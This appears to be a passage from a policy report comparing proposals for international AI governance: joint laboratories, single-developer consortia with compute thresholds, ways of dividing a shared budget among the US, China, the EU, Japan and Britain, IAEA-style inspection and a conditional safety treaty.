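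Ownership would be simple if the laboratory only ran tests. Developers would keep their models, and the laboratory would own its test results and tools. If the laboratory trained its own model, members would have to agree on who could use it and who would receive any profit. This would be easier to settle before training began, when nobody knew what the model would be worth.

### Does the laboratory need its own frontier model?

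A laboratory without its own frontier models may soon be studying outdated systems. Developers could reduce this problem for testing by giving the laboratory access to their latest models, but researchers studying how faults develop during training also need to see or repeat that training. Baines and colleagues faced this limit when they studied midtraining with public models.

*CERN for AI*, the most detailed European plan, would have the laboratory build frontier models. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues wrote it in 2024 for a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). It proposes €30–35 billion over three years to secure competitive computing infrastructure, or roughly €10–12 billion a year, about eight times what CERN's members owe for 2026.

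They had reason to ask for so much, because the EU's eight public supercomputers then had a total of about 32,000 AI chips, most of them an older type. Microsoft reportedly aimed to have the equivalent of 1.8 million by the end of 2024. Even the proposed budget would be much smaller than what Alphabet alone spends on buildings and equipment.

The laboratory would mainly aim to make AI trustworthy, pursuing several lines of research at once. It would have one centre for its researchers and between one and five for its computers, so several countries could host part of it. Companies could build on its basic research and, after screening, help to pay for it. Juijn and colleagues also expected the laboratory to improve Europe's economy and security. Those benefits could attract finance ministers who would not spend €10 billion a year on safety alone. But the laboratory would also be a new competitor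 in the AI race, and its managers could come under pressure to release a model because a rival had done so.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes a cheaper approach for what it calls "bridge powers". They could share data, experts to label it, and the expensive first stage of training, then back promising methods that don't depend on matching the largest companies' scale. They would specialise in AI for industries that need reliable tools. Such a laboratory might recover part of its costs from customers, but it could then neglect risks to people who aren't its customers.

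*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries jointly back the best AI laboratory in the world. A lesser laboratory would give neither country much reason to stop relying on its own companies, but building the best one would require both to share what they now most want to keep from each other, and the United States would have to reverse its policy on exporting chips to China. If the institution only had to find faults in AI models, guaranteed access to other developers' models would be much cheaper than training its own, and probably easier to negotiate.

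### A single developer for the most advanced models

Some proposals would create a joint laboratory and ban others from some AI development. Scholefield and colleagues describe one such proposal, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), made by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty includes a similar Joint AI Safety Laboratory. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a CIGI treaty proposal by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, also reserves some development for a joint laboratory.

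| Proposal | Only the joint body may build models above | Nobody may build models above |
|---|---|---|
| Bilge's treaty | 10²³ operations | 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations |
| MAGIC | 10²⁴ operations | No limit listed |
| CIGI's convention | "Tolerable" risk | "Unacceptable" risk, until adequate controls exist |

The figures are the number of calculations used to train a model. OpenAI used about 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. MAGIC's threshold is a tenth of that, and Bilge's lower threshold is a hundredth. Leading companies would have to give up their main line of work. Under Bilge's upper limit, even the joint laboratory could train a model with only two and a half times as many calculations as OpenAI used for GPT-4.

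A single, jointly funded developer would remove the race between companies, and its members could agree to wait for safety research to catch up. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) points out that members could also withhold money if they thought the project unsafe. This would be an effective check only if no member could afford to continue without the others.

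But Sastry and colleagues also warn that a CERN for AI could be "one of the most radical expansions of the power of international organizations". In the worst case, an oppressive government could use it to gain control of the technology. If there are several developers, customers and employees who distrust one can go to another, and a government that captures one company doesn't control the rest. Supporters of a monopoly therefore have to show that its members could prevent such a takeover, and Sastry and colleagues doubt that existing proposals include a satisfactory way to govern it.

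*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, models a more acceptable version on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. An American company held 61 per cent when governments founded Intelsat in 1964, and the American share fell as other countries used the satellites more. The United States would also lead the "Intelsat for AGI", but other countries would receive broad benefits. Forethought considers this unusually feasible for an international project and safer than a purely American one, though that doesn't show it would be safer than having no such project. China might also organise a rival system, as the Soviet Union did in response to Intelsat.

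The philosopher Nick Bostrom favours opening AI companies to investors worldwide, especially if AGI may arrive soon. This would require no new laboratory, and foreign investors would share the profits. But countries that can't afford the shares would get little, and shareholders who want a quick return may press a company to take more risks.

### Dividing $500 million a year

Members have to decide who pays, whichever design they choose. Suppose the United States, China, the EU, Britain and Japan want to give a grant fund or a testing laboratory $500 million a year. That is about fourteen times the Alignment Project's first round and roughly a third of what CERN's members owe for 2026.

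The first scale in the table uses International Monetary Fund estimates of GDP for 2025: about $30.6 trillion for the United States, $21.1 trillion for the EU, $19.4 trillion for China, $4.3 trillion for Japan and $4 trillion for Britain. The second caps the American share at 22 per cent, as the UN budget does, and splits the rest among the others in proportion to GDP.

The third scale follows computing power and is much less certain. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI listed the AI supercomputers it knew of and estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of their computing power and China about 15 per cent. The list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. The example gives the EU 5 per cent, Japan 3 per cent and Britain 2 per cent, though the Japanese and British figures are assumptions.

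| Payer | By GDP | By GDP, American share capped | By computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $193 million | $110 million | $375 million |
| EU | $133 million | $169 million | $25 million |
| China | $122 million | $155 million | $75 million |
| Japan | $27 million | $34 million | $15 million |
| Britain | $25 million | $32 million | $10 million |

The EU could object to paying more than a quarter of the budget under the GDP scale when American and Chinese companies build most of the models that need testing. China could ask for the kind of discount the UN gives poorer countries, because its income per person is less than a sixth of America's. The United States would probably demand a cap on its share. China and the EU would then each pay more than the country with the leading developers, which neither is likely to accept.

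Basing contributions on computing power would better reflect who creates the risk. The American government would object that its bill had nearly doubled, and that many of the computers on its territory serve foreign customers. China would pay less but might not want to declare how many chips it has. American export controls limit China's computing power, so they would reduce China's contribution and increase America's. Europe would save over $100 million a year, but would have little influence if votes were proportional to payments.

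Britain would have a complaint under any of these scales, because UK AISI already costs it more than twice its highest share in the table. It could ask for that spending to count toward its contribution. If the other countries asked the same for their national institutes, the fund might receive very little new money. Japan could accept either GDP scale more readily if its scientists were sure of a fair share of posts and grants.

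The contribution scale also affects who controls decisions. Suppose a decision needed the support of three of the five members and at least 51 per cent of contributions, similar to the rule in CERN's Finance Committee. On the GDP scale, the United States, Britain and Japan would together contribute 49 per cent, so they would need the EU or China to pass a decision. On the computing scale, nothing could pass without the United States. If the scale gave equal weight to GDP and computing power, the United States would pay $284 million, or 57 per cent, and have the same veto. Members could avoid that veto by charging more to those with more computing power but giving each member an equal vote, if the largest payer agreed.

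Intelsat's members eventually paid in proportion to their use of its satellites. A testing laboratory could similarly charge for each model it examined, but governments would then save money by sending it fewer models.

### Researchers or inspectors?

The usual alternative to the CERN model is an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Norway's prime minister also had in mind when he launched the Call for Control. The argument for inspectors is that enforcement is scarcer than research. Companies, charities and governments already pay for safety research, but no international body has the right to enter a data centre and stop a dangerous training run, and another $500 million for research wouldn't create that right.

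Frazier (2024) argues in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* that, while AI is still young, an international research body has the best chance of detecting its risks and identifying its benefits. The limits of current testing give his argument some support. Scholefield and colleagues quote UK AISI's admission that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help someone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well isn't necessarily dangerous, so inspectors who relied on such a test could stop harmless projects.

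His argument is weaker for measures that need no scientific breakthrough. Nuclear plants already undergo computer security checks, and governments could require the same of AI developers now. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible way to check compliance with an AI agreement, followed by remote sensing, such as satellite images, and then inspections. Instruments built into chips come last because they need more research. An inspectorate could therefore begin with shipping records and known data centres while a fund paid scientists to develop the chip instruments.

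The IAEA and CERN models also have more in common than their names suggest. The IAEA has laboratories near Vienna that analyse samples its inspectors collect, and it helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. Its regular budget, a little over €400 million a year, comes from assessed contributions and is similar in size to the $500 million example. Unlike CERN's scientists, its inspectors have a legal right to visit other people's sites, and money can't substitute for that right.

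Joint development and inspection should probably be separate, however, because an inspector from another organisation would have less reason to overlook the joint developer's mistakes. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after critics accused it of being too lenient with the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) separates the tasks by proposing national regulation and two bodies modelled on nuclear agreements alongside a joint developer led by the United States.

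### Money in exchange for restraint

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose in their review, applies the same rules to everyone, with no exemption for an international laboratory, unlike MAGIC. It would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and they think it can be effective only if the United States and China join.

The treaty would set a threshold for computing power, and cloud companies would report how much their customers used. Once a model exceeded the threshold, AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test it during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes found an unacceptable danger, the government responsible would have to make the developer pause.

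The institutes would choose the threshold and revise it. Other proposals set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, partly because researchers disagree about how well computing power predicts danger. Better training methods produce the same abilities with less computing, so a fixed threshold would gradually let through more dangerous models.

This treaty mostly imposes restrictions, and its recommendations include no common budget. Each government would pay for its own institute. A country without one couldn't check anything, so members might jointly fund regional institutes. If only American officials examined American models, China would have little reason to believe their results, so a jointly funded team could repeat some of the tests. A fund could also pay for evidence that could persuade a doubtful government to order a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts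 with the steps needed to make a biological weapon.

Scholefield and colleagues recognise that governments may act only after AI has caused visible harm. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 helped bring about the Call for Control, but the Call is not binding.

The paper considers three rewards that could persuade countries to join: a joint research programme, benefit sharing and trade. It finds benefit sharing and trade more promising, because outsiders can read published research anyway, while members can reserve their computers and markets for each other.

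In benefit sharing, countries that lead in AI give others some of their resources or technology. A member might receive computing time for its universities, or a model that helps its clinics diagnose disease. Computing time is the better reward for keeping promises, because the providers can cut it off if the member breaks the rules, but they can't take back a model the member has already downloaded. Leading states may also like benefit sharing because it brings their companies new customers, though the recipients could become dependent on those companies.

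This reward would do little to attract the United States or China, which already have advanced models. Each would join mainly to get the other to show restraint. Benefit sharing would instead help bring in countries where developers might otherwise move to escape the rules.

Trade could put pressure on the same countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that certifies whole countries instead of individual companies. A certified country would have to enforce common standards. It would also refuse AI products from uncertified countries and restrict their supply of specialised chips. As Barrett found with trade penalties in climate treaties, the threat would be weak unless enough large markets took part.

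A complete halt would still leave some research to pay for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting the development of AI far more capable than people until it can be done safely. Establishing when it is safe would require research, and companies forbidden to build such systems would have less commercial reason to fund it. Members of a stricter agreement might therefore need to pay for more of the safety research themselves.
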